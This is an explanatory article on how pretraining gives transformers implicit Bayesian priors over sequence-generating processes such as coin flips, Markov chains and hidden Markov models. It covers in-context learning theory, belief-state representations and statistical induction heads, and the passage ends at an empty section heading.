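# The Priors over Sequence-Generating Processes That Pretraining Gives Transformers

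## Sequence-generating processes and what a prior over them is

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token of a text, where a token is a word, a piece of a word or a single character. Developers produce one by *pretraining*, which means running the network over a very large body of text and adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gives more probability to the token that came next. Nothing in this procedure is specific to language. Given a string of coin flips, the same network will assign probabilities to heads and tails, and any such forecast carries an assumption about how the string was produced. For example, heads always has probability one half if the string came from a fair coin, but is much more likely after heads than after tails if it came from a machine that tends to repeat its last output.

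Most language models today are *transformers*, whose characteristic operation is *attention*. At each position, the network scores the earlier positions for relevance to the current one and adds up information from them in proportion to the scores. Attention lets a forecast of the next coin flip depend on the number of heads so far, or on what followed the previous tails (which circuits called induction heads look up).

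*In-context learning* occurs when a model's predictions improve because of material in the prompt, the text a user supplies, with no change to the model's weights. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with OpenAI's GPT-3. After one line giving Albert Einstein's nationality and another giving Mahatma Gandhi's, the model's most probable completion of "Marie Curie was" is "Polish". Similarly, a model could learn from a prompt of a hundred coin flips with eighty heads that heads is common in that string.

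### The processes

A *sequence-generating process* is a rule, usually involving chance, that produces a sequence one symbol at a time. Two symbols, H and T, are enough to show the main varieties.

In an *independent process*, each outcome comes from the same distribution regardless of earlier outcomes, as with a coin that has a fixed probability θ of heads. Sequences from such a coin are *exchangeable*, meaning that their probability does not depend on the order of the outcomes, so HHTT and HTHT are equally likely. If θ is unknown, the sequences are still exchangeable, but earlier flips help predict the next one because they give information about θ. If every value of θ is equally plausible before the first flip, the correct probability that the next flip is heads, after k heads in n flips, is (k+1)/(n+2). Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) measure language models against this formula in *Same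 Answer, Different Future*.

In a *Markov chain of order k*, the next symbol depends only on the last k symbols. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) specifies that the rule stays the same throughout the sequence. For order 1 and two symbols, H and T, two probabilities define the rule. Meyniel, Maheu and Dehaene (2016), in *Human Inferences about Sequences*, picture them as two biased coins, one flipped after every H and the other after every T. If both coins have the same chance of heads, the chain is an independent process. If a switch is equally likely after either symbol, H and T are equally common in the long run, and only the rate of repetition can differ from that of a fair coin. The number of probabilities grows quickly with k. A binary chain of order 10 has 1,024 possible contexts, each with its own probability, and a short prompt will contain most of them rarely or never.

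A *hidden Markov model* generates symbols using states that the observer cannot see. Suppose someone owns two coins, one landing heads 90 percent of the time and the other 10 percent, and after each flip swaps them with probability 0.05. The observer sees the flips but not the swaps. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) defines the general form as a set of hidden states and, for each symbol x, a matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ whose entry in row i and column j is the joint probability of emitting x and moving from state i to state j. The best forecast requires the *belief state*, which is the probability of each hidden state given everything observed so far. After seeing x, the observer multiplies the belief state, written as a row of probabilities, by T⁽ˣ⁾ and rescales the result to sum to one. If the two coins are equally likely to be used first,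 then after four heads in a row the probability that the next flip will use the heads-heavy coin is about 0.94. In general, the best forecast depends on more than any fixed number of recent symbols, so a Markov chain can only approximate such a process.

*Repeating patterns* such as HTTHTTHTT are deterministic. This one is formally an order-2 Markov chain whose transition probabilities are all 0 or 1, but a predictor that includes the pattern as a separate hypothesis can settle on it after a few cycles, long before it could confidently estimate a general order-2 chain.

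All of these are *stationary*, meaning their statistical rules do not change over time. In other processes, the coin's bias or the chain's transition probabilities change suddenly midway. *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* (2026) studies tasks that switch at an unknown point, and notes that nearly all theory of in-context learning assumes no such switch. A predictor that allows for change should discount old evidence. The simplest way is to multiply the weight of past evidence by a *discount factor* γ at each new observation, where a γ of 1 means no forgetting. Meyniel and colleagues fitted a forgetful model like this to recordings of people's brain responses to random streams of sounds. The best fit corresponds to a γ of about 0.94, which halves an observation's weight after about 11 new ones.

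### From a prior to a forecast

A *prior* over processes gives each candidate process a weight before the first symbol arrives, with the weights summing to one. Each new symbol then shifts weight towards the processes that made it likely. Writing s for the sequence so far, x for a possible next symbol and h for a candidate process, the forecast is

$$P(x \mid s) = \sum_h P(x \mid s, h)\,P(h \mid s), \qquad P(h \mid s) = \frac{P(h)\,P(s \mid h)}{\sum_{h'} P(h')\,P(s \mid h')}.$$

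The right-hand expression is Bayes' rule, and P(h | s) is the *posterior* weight of process h, its probability given the sequence so far. The left-hand expression is the *posterior predictive*, the average of the processes' next-symbol forecasts, weighted by their posterior weights.

Suppose a predictor splits its prior equally between a fair coin and a chain that starts at random and then repeats its last outcome with probability 0.8. The predictor observes HHHH, which has probability 0.5⁴ = 0.0625 under the fair coin and 0.5 × 0.8³ = 0.256 under the chain. The chain's posterior weight is therefore 0.256/(0.256 + 0.0625), or 0.80, and the probability of another H is 0.80 × 0.8 + 0.20 × 0.5, about 0.74.

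Now let the second process repeat with probability 0.2, so that it tends to alternate. It produces HHHH with probability 0.5 × 0.2³ = 0.004, which leaves it a posterior weight of only 0.06, and H gets 0.06 × 0.2 + 0.94 × 0.5, about 0.48. The data are the same and the forecasts fall on opposite sides of one half. They are also unequally far from it, since a run of heads is strong evidence for the repeating chain and strong evidence against the alternating one. The gap is widest early on, when the prior does most of the work:

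| Sequence so far | Fair coin or repeating chain | Fair coin or alternating chain | Coin of unknown bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| HH | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| HHH | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.80 |
| HHHH | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.83 |

The (k+1)/(n+2) rule in the last column gives a repeat even more probability than the repeating chain does, although it treats the flips as independent once the bias is fixed. Forecasting a repeat after a streak of heads can therefore come from an expectation that flips depend on each other or from an inference that the coin favours heads. These two explanations lead to different forecasts once a tail appears. After HHHHT, the rule still gives heads a probability of 0.71, while the mixture with the repeating chain gives it only 0.31, because a repeat would now be another tail.

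The prior can also cover a continuous range of candidates. In *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026), each training sequence comes from a freshly drawn transition rule, so the prior is a distribution over all such rules and an integral replaces the sum. A predictor can also use selection, forecasting from the single most probable hypothesis instead of averaging over all of them. Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues (2023) contrast the two methods in *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*. With selection, the two forecasts after HHHH would be 0.8 and 0.5. As data accumulate, the forecast changes smoothly under averaging but jumps under selection when a different hypothesis becomes the most probable. Bigelow and colleagues took abrupt shifts in GPT-3.5's output as a sign of selection.

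### Implicit priors, and what they are easily confused with

A transformer predicts as if it had started with a weighting of possible processes before seeing the sequence. This weighting is its *implicit prior*. The model contains no explicit list of processes and their weights, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says that at test time it "does not explicitly run Bayes' rule over a written-down prior". A separate section covers the argument that next-token training should produce an implicit prior; this section covers how to observe one.

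A single forecast is not enough to identify a predictor's prior. Before the first flip of a coin, a predictor certain that the coin is fair and one with a uniform prior over its bias both give heads a probability of 0.5. After four heads, they give 0.5 and 0.83 respectively. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, estimate the whole prior from sequences the model generates. They trained a transformer on binary sequences whose bias was uniformly distributed, had it generate many long sequences from an empty prompt, and computed the share of ones in each. The distribution of these shares was close to uniform, matching the training prior. After a prompt of 5 ones and 27 zeros, the same procedure gave a distribution close to the exact posterior. The method assumes that the model's output is exchangeable (or has the equivalent property for Markov chains),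 which is reasonable for a small transformer trained on coin flips but much less obvious for one trained on the internet.

The implicit prior often matches the frequencies of processes in the training data, but the two are not the same thing. Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, trained one small transformer on coins with a bias of 0.2 or 0.8 and another on coins with any bias, then tested both on coins of the first kind. Over 256 predictions, the specialised model's loss was 2.293 bits lower than the other's, and exact Bayesian calculation gives a difference of 2.290 bits. But Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, found a clear mismatch. They trained transformers on data from a fixed set of "urns", each with its own proportions of coloured balls. Once the set was large enough, the transformers predicted as if any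 urn were possible, including urns that never occurred in training, even though predictions based only on the training urns would have fitted the training data better.

Part of the explanation lies in *inductive bias*, a preference for some solutions that comes from the architecture or training procedure rather than the data. Inductive bias is also called a prior. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) describes it as a prior over functions, which favours some of the many functions that fit the data. But an inductive bias ranks the prediction rules a network might learn, whereas an implicit prior is part of the rule it has learned and ranks the processes that might have produced a given prompt. Feder and Urbanke express the distinction in terms of what the network must learn. It must learn the right predictor across training sequences, and then infer each new sequence's parameters from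 that sequence.

A model's description of a distribution can differ from the distribution of its samples. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to choose A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. It chose A in all 200 calls. When asked to describe the distribution, it gave 0.70 and 0.30. This contrast is somewhat weak evidence because the prompt already contained the numbers, but it also held for opinion surveys, where the prompt did not contain the answer. Describing the spread of responses in one call gave less than half the error of sampling simulated respondents one by one.

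Jang and colleagues traced much of the mismatch between requested and produced distributions to *post-training*, the later stages that turn a pretrained network into an assistant. In OLMo-2, a model whose developers released every stage, the average distance between the two distributions, on a scale from 0 to 1, grew from 0.24 after pretraining to 0.44 after post-training. An odd pattern in a chat model's coin flips is therefore weak evidence about what the model learned in pretraining.

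Li and colleagues found a similar split in the opposite direction. They showed open-weight models a record of 64 coin flips and compared the probability each model gave to the next flip with its stated estimate of how many heads to expect in the next hundred. In Llama-3.1-8B, the next-flip probability followed the proportion of heads in the record fairly well, with a slope of 0.74 where 1 would be perfect, but the stated estimate hardly moved, with a slope of 0.02. The format of the record also mattered. Across nine models, new flips shifted the stated estimates as if the record contained 20 to 53 flips when the prompt listed them individually, and 9 to 151 when it gave only the totals. An ideal observer would count 64 in both cases. A large model may therefore have no single implicit prior that holds across ways of asking, so a measured prior is best attributed to a model and a prompt format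 together.

### Persistence and alternation bias

*Persistence bias* means giving too much probability to a repeat of the last outcome, and *alternation bias* means giving too much to a switch. Both are measured relative to the process that produced the sequence. After HHHH, the forecast of 0.74 for another H shows strong persistence bias if a fair coin produced the sequence, but it is slightly too low if the repeating chain did.

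Both biases have older names from the study of people. The *gambler's fallacy* is alternation bias about a random device. Farmer, Warren and Hahn (2017), in *Who “Believes” in the Gambler’s Fallacy and Why?*, define it as the mistaken belief that tails becomes more likely as a run of heads from an unbiased coin gets longer. The *hot-hand belief* is the expectation that a streak will continue, typically that a basketball player who has just scored several times will score again. Few people ignore streaks. Navarrete, Santamaría and Froimovitch (2015), in *Small samples and evolution*, cite casino data in which only about 15 percent of roulette players who had seen a streak of six or more disregarded it in their next bet.

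The same person can expect a streak to continue or to reverse, depending on what they think produces it. Rao and Hastie (2023), in *Predicting Outcomes in a Sequence of Binary Events*, showed participants sequences of eight outcomes from a bingo cage, an investment analyst or a company's share price. When participants knew nothing about the underlying rates, most expected streaks to continue, and each repetition added about 5 percentage points to the average probability they gave to another, even for the bingo cage. A bias towards reversal appeared only for the cage, and only when participants knew that the two colours had a fixed and equal chance. Rao and Hastie favour an explanation from the economist Matthew Rabin, in which people reason as if a random device drew balls from a small urn without putting them back. If the urn starts with five red and five blue balls, four reds in a row leave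 one red among six, and the probability of another red falls to 0.17. When the mix of colours is uncertain, an observer who sees a long enough streak of reds instead concludes that the urn held mostly red.

Limited experience may also contribute. Any four tosses of a fair coin are equally likely to give HHHH or HHTT, but HHHH takes about 30 tosses on average to first appear, and HHTT takes about 16. Someone who watches only 20 tosses is therefore less likely to see HHHH at all.

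Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Amos Tversky concluded in the 1980s that basketball fans who believed in the hot hand were seeing streaks in what was effectively chance. Joshua Miller and Adam Sanjurjo later found an error in that analysis, and when they corrected it, the original data showed significant streak shooting. The size of the effect in actual games is still disputed, but a forecaster who expects a good run to continue may have the right prior for basketball.

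## Why next-token training should produce a prior

The argument that training gives a network an implicit prior has four premises:

1. On sequences from a mixture of processes, the posterior predictive has the lowest expected loss of any predictor.
2. A trained network comes close to the posterior predictive on sequences like its training data.
3. The same network, with the same weights, also forecasts unfamiliar sequences, so its prior carries over to them.
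4. An observer can work out the prior from the forecasts.

The first premise is a theorem, but whether the other three hold depends on the network, the data and the test. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) argued that training on many tasks yields near-Bayesian predictors. Xie and colleagues (2021) began the Bayesian account of in-context learning in language models.

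### The best predictor for a mixture

In the mixture from the previous section, half the sequences come from a fair coin and half from a chain that repeats its last outcome with probability 0.8. Among 32,000 training sequences, about 1,000 from the coin and 4,096 from the chain will begin with HHHH. Another H follows in about 500 of the coin's sequences and 3,277 of the chain's, which is 3,777 out of 5,096, or 0.74, the same number Bayes' rule gave. A network that matches these frequencies of continuations therefore also matches the posterior predictive, even though the training sequences aren't labeled with the process that produced them.

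Training pushes a network towards those frequencies through the *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the symbol that came next. Write ξ for the probabilities that the mixture gives to sequences and π for those of the network. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, give the derivation in one line:

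$$\mathbb{E}_\xi[-\log \pi(x_{1:N})] - \mathbb{E}_\xi[-\log \xi(x_{1:N})] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\xi\,\|\,\pi) \ge 0.$$

The left side is the network's expected loss minus the loss of a predictor that uses the mixture's own probabilities. The right side is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when the two are identical. A sequence's probability is the product of its next-symbol probabilities, so a network that matches ξ on whole sequences must also match ξ's forecast at every step, which is the posterior predictive. The result holds for any architecture.

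A network's loss on one process therefore depends on every other process in the training mixture. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, trained transformers on coins with evenly spaced biases, one coin per sequence, and tested them on a fair coin. The loss rose over the first flips before it fell. With three coins of bias 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, the best first forecast for heads is 0.5, which gives a loss of 1 bit per flip on a fair coin. After one head, weight shifts towards the 3/4 coin, which raises the forecast to 0.58 and the expected loss to 1.02 bits. A network trained only on the fair coin would keep forecasting 0.5, so its loss would not rise.

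The mixture also determines how quickly the excess loss disappears. With three coins, it eventually falls exponentially, because the data soon rule out the two biased ones. With many coins, some are nearly fair and take far longer to rule out. Averaged over a large set of coins, the excess loss after ℓ flips is about 1/(2ℓ) nats (a nat is 1.44 bits), so doubling the context length halves it. When every training sequence comes from the same biased coin, context doesn't help, and Riechers and colleagues found no in-context improvement.

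### Prompts as unusual documents

The derivation covers sequences drawn from the mixture, but typical prompts are not drawn from it. Xie and colleagues modelled pretraining documents as the output of hidden Markov models. Each document has a hidden "concept", such as the layout of a short biography, which fixes the transition probabilities between hidden states. Biographies tend to move from name to nationality to occupation. In a prompt that lists names and nationalities, "German" may be followed by "Mahatma Gandhi". Such a transition hardly ever occurs in a biography, so the prompt is improbable even under the right concept.

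They proved that the right concept still wins if each example contains enough evidence for it. For every rival concept θ, the condition is

$$\sum_{j=2}^{k} \mathrm{KL}_j(\theta^*\,\|\,\theta) > \epsilon_{\text{start}} + \epsilon_{\text{delim}},$$

where θ* is the concept behind the prompt and k is the number of tokens in an example. The left side is the expected evidence for θ* over θ from the tokens of one example. The right side is the misleading evidence that can come from the unnatural joins between examples. If the two sides are 0.5 and 0.2 nats, the odds in favour of θ* grow by a factor of about 1.35 with each example, and by about 400 over 20 examples. With ever more examples, the other concepts lose all their weight and the forecast becomes optimal, provided that examples start in hidden states typical of the concept. Rivals too similar to θ* to meet the condition do limited harm,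 because they produce similar forecasts. In that case the extra error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/k.

The proof assumes that the network fits the pretraining distribution exactly and that the prompt's concept, θ*, was among those in pretraining. It therefore does not show that training achieves this fit, and it does not cover new concepts. It also assumes that the token separating the examples does not strongly favour a wrong concept, and that any hidden state can follow any other under θ*.

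Xie and colleagues also trained networks on about 10 million tokens of synthetic documents generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt, but not when pretraining used only one concept. In-context learning also failed after pretraining on random transitions, although that data contained every possible transition between tokens. In-context learning therefore depended on the mixture of concepts. The experiments are weaker evidence that the networks were Bayesian, because Xie and colleagues did not compare them with a known optimal predictor, as Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*.

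### How close trained networks come

For a network to reach the optimum, some setting of its weights must produce the optimal forecasts, and training must find that setting (Genewein and colleagues, 2023). Genewein and colleagues tested both conditions on coins whose bias changes at unannounced points, for which exact Bayesian algorithms exist. They trained transformers and recurrent networks on sequences of 256 flips. Recurrent networks read a sequence one symbol at a time and update an internal summary. The best of ten training runs nearly matched the exact algorithm for almost every architecture and pattern of change, although some typical runs were noticeably worse. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues had earlier found similar behaviour on simpler prediction and gambling tasks (*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, 2020). They also found that the trained and optimal agents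 could approximately simulate each other's internal computation.

These conditions are favourable because the problems are small and the supply of new sequences is steady. However, on a fixed training set, the empirical distribution of the training sequences minimises the loss, provided the model can represent it, according to *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024). A large network trained on a small set for long enough could therefore lower its loss by memorising the sequences, which would move it away from the mixture.

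Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, bound the distance from the optimum for a simplified transformer on regression tasks. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the gap is at most

$$m^{-2\alpha/d} + \frac{m}{pN} + \frac{1}{N},$$

where m is the number of features the network computes, N is the number of pretraining prompts, p is the number of examples in each, and α and d describe the smoothness and dimension of the problem. Extra features allow a better approximation but need more data to fit. The last term does not shrink as prompts get longer. Each prompt is a single draw from the mixture of tasks, so a network can learn how common the tasks are only by seeing many prompts. The simplified transformer gives equal attention to all examples and ignores their order. Wakayama and Suzuki say that examples which depend on one another may need non-uniform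 attention, so the bound does not extend to Markov chains in general.

A model can also have a low average loss and still make large errors on rare inputs. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, a 12-layer transformer and a recurrent network a third of its size had almost the same loss on held-out documents, 1.33 and 1.35. On prompts with 64 examples, the transformer was right 81 percent of the time and the recurrent network 96 percent. Such prompts are so unlikely to occur as documents that errors on them barely affect the average loss. Xie and colleagues suggest that the recurrent network did better because it works more like a hidden Markov model.

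### Beliefs about hidden states inside the network

Optimal forecasting of a hidden Markov model requires the belief state, so an optimal network should contain a version of it. Good forecasts alone do not reveal how a network computes them, so testing this means looking inside the network. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer on a process with three hidden states. A belief about three states can be plotted as a point in a triangle, and for this process the reachable points form a fractal. The researchers fitted a linear map from the network's *residual stream*, the vector that each layer reads and adds to, onto the correct belief states. The map reproduced the fractal. When they shuffled which belief went with which input, the pattern collapsed to a point.

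In this process, each belief state gives a different next-symbol forecast, so a network that represented only its forecasts could pass the test. Shai and colleagues therefore used a second process, which emits two random bits and then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-symbol forecast. Distances between the network's representations tracked distances between belief states (R² = 0.95) much better than distances between next-symbol forecasts (R² = 0.31). The network had kept information that was useful only for predicting later symbols. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) interprets attention as moving information around the triangle to build these beliefs.

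The same research group later found that transformers tend to represent independent processes separately, a tendency that the loss does not explain. In *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026), each token combined the outputs of five independent hidden processes, with nothing to mark the separate parts. A joint belief about all five processes takes 242 numbers to represent, while a separate belief about each takes 10 in total. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95 percent of the variation in the network's activations, and the tendency persisted in networks with room for all 242 numbers.

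The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones. An observer who cannot tell which tokens are noise should hold correlated beliefs about the five processes, so tracking them separately loses information. The networks still settled on about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. At high noise levels, they later used more dimensions, as continued training rewarded the extra accuracy. Because of this inductive bias, a network stopped early would predict as if the five processes were independent given the tokens, even though in the training data they are not.

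Similar representations appear in models trained on text. Balcells and colleagues gave six open-weight models prompts of 20,000 letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of which came from families designed for the study. Linear maps recovered the belief states with peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. Replacing a model's representation of one belief with that of another moved its forecasts towards those implied by the new belief. However, this effect might come from the part of a belief that determines the next symbol. The processes were also chosen to have low randomness. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026), the training text carried a hidden variable with eight states, and the model represented a noisier version of the optimal observer's beliefs.

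These results are more direct evidence of inference about hidden states than of a prior over processes. A network trained on a single hidden Markov model does not need to infer which process generated its input. The models that Balcells and colleagues studied did need to, and their forecasts took 5,000 to 10,000 tokens to settle. But the belief measurements came from positions after 15,000 tokens, where any prior over processes should have little influence.

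### Sequences the mixture rarely or never produces

A network uses the same weights, and so the same function, to forecast familiar and unfamiliar sequences, but that function may not be the posterior predictive on the unfamiliar ones. The expected loss weights each error by the probability of the sequence it occurs on. Suppose the training data come from coins with uniformly distributed bias. The alternating string HTHT… of length 20 then appears about once in 3.9 million sequences. The correct probability of heads after it is 0.5, but a network that continued the pattern instead would add almost nothing to its expected loss. Whether a network gets the string right depends on its inductive bias. A network that had learned to count heads would get it right even without having seen it, while one that had learned something about common strings might not. If the mixture gives a sequence probability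 zero, the loss does not constrain the forecast, and Bayes' rule does not define one.

Small changes of distribution seem to leave the prior in place. Genewein and colleagues (2023) trained networks on coins whose bias changed according to one statistical pattern, then tested them on coins that followed another. Networks trained on one pattern performed almost exactly like the Bayesian algorithm built for that pattern, even though it no longer applied. Networks trained on a second pattern, which favoured changes at the midpoint of the sequence and then at the midpoints of each half, did slightly better than the exact algorithm. Those that had fitted the training pattern best were the least robust. All the networks got worse on sequences longer than the 256 flips used in training, but they did not fail completely. For their simplified transformer, Wakayama and Suzuki derive a penalty that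 grows in proportion to the distance between the training and test inputs.

Results conflict on whether transformers can predict processes that were absent from training. Xie and colleagues found that a transformer trained on five concepts failed to learn in context from prompts based on new ones. But the transformers that Wurgaft and colleagues trained on a large enough set of urns made predictions as if any urn were possible, and the models that Balcells and colleagues tested eventually predicted hidden Markov models that they had probably never encountered. One likely reason for the difference is the number of processes in training. Experiments that vary the training mixture can test this directly.

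Inputs far outside the training distribution can have effects that no prior explains. Genewein and colleagues (2025) took a transformer trained on coins of uniformly distributed bias and searched for a short prefix that would make it forecast a coin of bias 0.2 optimally. None of the 64 possible strings of six flips was good enough, but six optimised vectors that corresponded to no symbol were. Even these vectors could not make the network predict as if the coin's bias were equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, though retraining the weights could. The Bayesian account predicts this limit for ordinary prefixes, because evidence tends to concentrate belief on one bias.

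### Recovering the prior from forecasts

Short tests can fail to distinguish priors that lead to very different forecasts later, even when the predictors are perfectly Bayesian. Suppose one predictor assigns equal probability to every possible bias of a coin, where the bias is the chance of heads, and another assigns equal probability to just two biases, about 0.211 and 0.789. Their forecasts for the first three flips are identical, whatever the outcomes. After three heads, they put the probability of another head at 0.80 and 0.78, a difference that would be easy to miss. After 30 heads in a row, the probabilities are 0.97 and 0.79.

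More data do not help an observer identify a predictor's prior if the observer is also unsure how much weight the predictor gives to evidence. For example, a predictor with prior density proportional to θ(1−θ) favours nearly fair coins. If it counts every flip twice, it gives heads a probability of (2k+2)/(2n+4) after k heads in n flips. This equals (k+1)/(n+2), the forecast of a predictor with a uniform prior that counts each flip once, so the two agree on every sequence. This ambiguity matters in practice because Li and colleagues found that language models' stated estimates often give a record of flips too much or too little weight.

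Iterated prompting is one way to elicit a prior from a large model. In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) adapted this method from experiments on people. They gave GPT-4 the results of ten coin flips and asked for the probability of heads if the same coin were thrown another 100 times. They then simulated ten flips with that probability, put the results in a new prompt, and repeated the process for 12 rounds in each of 100 chains. The final answers clustered near 0 and 1, which Zhu and Griffiths interpret as a U-shaped prior over the coin's bias.

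The method works because the prior is the one distribution of answers that a round leaves unchanged. If hypotheses h follow the prior p(h), then data d simulated from them follow p(d), and new hypotheses drawn from the posterior follow

$$\sum_d p(h' \mid d)\,p(d) = p(h').$$

Chains with different starting points converge to the same distribution if they run long enough. This requires the model to use the same prior in every round and update it by Bayes' rule, with a likelihood that matches how the experimenter simulates data. Each answer must also be a random draw from the model's posterior rather than its best guess.

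It is doubtful that a chat model meets the last requirement, since GPT-4o, a close relative of GPT-4, failed to sample from the probabilities in its prompt in Jang and colleagues' test. A model that only repeated the proportion of heads it had just seen, answering 0.7 after seven heads in ten flips, would also produce a U shape. Its answers would drift at random until they reached 0 or 1 and then stay there, because a coin with either probability always lands the same way. From Zhu and Griffiths' starting values of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, well over half of such chains would get stuck within 12 rounds. The coin result is therefore weak evidence about GPT-4's prior.

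Zhu and Griffiths checked the method on a different task, in which GPT-4 judged from counts of DNA fragments how strongly a protein affects a gene. The elicited prior predicted a new set of these judgements well, but a uniform prior was almost as good. For proteins that switch the gene on, the elicited prior's predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with GPT-4's answers, against 0.85 for the uniform prior and 0.79 for one that psychologists had proposed for people. For proteins that block the gene, the correlations were 0.79, 0.72 and 0.68 respectively, but the uniform prior had a slightly smaller average error than the elicited one.

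## Statistical induction heads: estimating a Markov chain from the prompt

Nobody knows the exact mixture of processes in a large language model's training text, which makes the model's implicit prior hard to check. Small networks trained on artificial sequences avoid this problem because the researchers choose the mixture. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on sequences from order-1 Markov chains, using a new chain for each sequence so that memorising any one chain's transition probabilities would not help. The networks had to learn to estimate the probabilities from the sequence itself, and the networks were small enough for the researchers to see how they did it.

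### The task and the best forecast

A chain with k states needs k lists of probabilities, one for each state it can leave. Edelman and colleagues drew each list from a uniform Dirichlet distribution, which treats all lists of k probabilities that sum to one as equally likely. With two states, A and B, the probability of B after A is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and so is the probability of B after B. With three states, each list is a random point in a triangle, where each corner gives one state a probability of 1. Most of the experiments used two or three states and sequences of 100 symbols.

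For such chains, the best estimate of the probability that state j comes next is

$$\frac{c_{ij}+1}{N_i+k},$$

where i is the current state, N_i is the number of times the sequence has already left state i, and c_ij is the number of those moves that went to j. With two states, this is the rule for a coin of unknown bias, applied separately to the symbols that follow A and the symbols that follow B.

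The string BBBAABABABA ends in A. B followed three of the four earlier As, so the raw bigram estimate of the probability that B comes next is 3/4. Adding one to each count gives 4/6, or 2/3. The unigram estimate is 6/11, because six of the eleven symbols are B.

The 1 added to each count comes from the prior. If the training rows came from a Dirichlet distribution concentrated around even probabilities, the best rule would add a larger number. Adding 10, for example, would lower the forecast for B from 0.67 to 0.54.

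The formula leaves out one small piece of evidence. In the experiments, the first symbol came from the chain's long-run frequencies, so an opening B suggests that B is common. Including this evidence raises the forecast for the example to about 0.69, but the correction becomes negligible in long sequences.

This prior allows both repeating and alternating chains, and it treats the two symbols' rows as unrelated. After HHHHT, the bigram rule gives heads a probability of 0.5, because nothing in the string has followed a tail yet.

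### How two attention layers compute it

Edelman and colleagues showed that a transformer with two attention layers and one attention head in each can compute the raw bigram estimate. (A head does its own scoring and adding up, and a layer can contain several.) In the first layer, each position attends to the position just before it and copies the symbol there, so it holds both its own symbol and its predecessor's. In the second layer, the last position attends equally to every position whose predecessor symbol matches its own symbol, and averages those positions' own symbols.

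| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own symbol | B | B | B | A | A | B | A | B | A | B | A |
| Copied predecessor | – | B | B | B | A | A | B | A | B | A | B |
| Matches the final A | | | | | yes | yes | | yes | | yes | |

The four positions match because each comes right after an earlier A. Their symbols are A, B, B and B, so B gets a weight of 3/4.

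A single attention layer cannot do this. It can score an earlier position by the symbol there and by how far back it is, but without a previous layer that position holds no information about its neighbour.

Edelman and colleagues found these attention patterns in trained two-layer networks. The circuit is a variant of the *induction head*, which researchers had already found in language models. An ordinary induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current symbol and copies the symbol that followed it. In the example, the most recent earlier A is at position 9, so copying from there would predict B with near certainty. A *statistical* induction head uses all the earlier occurrences and bases its prediction on how often each symbol followed them.

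The circuit described so far has no prior. It returns 3/4 instead of 2/3, and if B had never followed A, it would give B a probability of zero. Feder and Urbanke divide the best forecast into selecting the relevant past symbols, counting them, and turning the counts into probabilities. Attention can do the first two. The training prior determines the third, which for uniform rows is the add-one rule. Feder and Urbanke hypothesize that the feed-forward layers learn this rule, but Edelman and colleagues' networks came close to the optimal loss without feed-forward layers. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* proposes that trained attention may match contexts only partially and get its added counts from a marker at the start of the sequence.

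### Uniform, unigram and bigram phases

Edelman and colleagues used KL divergence to compare the networks' forecasts during training with three simple strategies. At first the networks gave every symbol the same probability. The loss then fell quickly to the level of the unigram estimate and stayed on a plateau near it for a long time, before a second sudden drop brought it close to the optimum. The forecasts were close to the unigram estimate during the plateau and moved to the bigram estimate during the second drop. Ten networks with different random starting points all went through these phases, although the second drop came at different times.

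One-layer networks never got past the unigram phase. Training them eight times as long made no notable difference, and neither did adding feed-forward layers or changing how the network represented positions.

Edelman and colleagues also tried chains of order 2, where the best forecast is a *trigram* estimate, based on what followed earlier occurrences of the last two symbols. For example, BBBAABABABA ends in BA, which occurred three times before, followed once by A and twice by B. The raw trigram estimate for B is therefore 2/3, and the smoothed one is 3/5. Networks with three heads in each layer went through four phases, from uniform to unigram to bigram to trigram forecasts. Networks with a single head did no better than the bigram estimate. That makes sense if each head in the first layer copies one earlier symbol, because matching a pair then takes two heads.

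Something similar seems to happen in language models. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports that earlier studies found induction heads appear after bigram learning. In those models, bigram learning means learning which words tend to follow each other across the training text and storing this in the weights. Edelman and colleagues' task has no such general frequencies, and the induction head instead computes the bigram estimate from the prompt.

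### Why the unigram phase lasts

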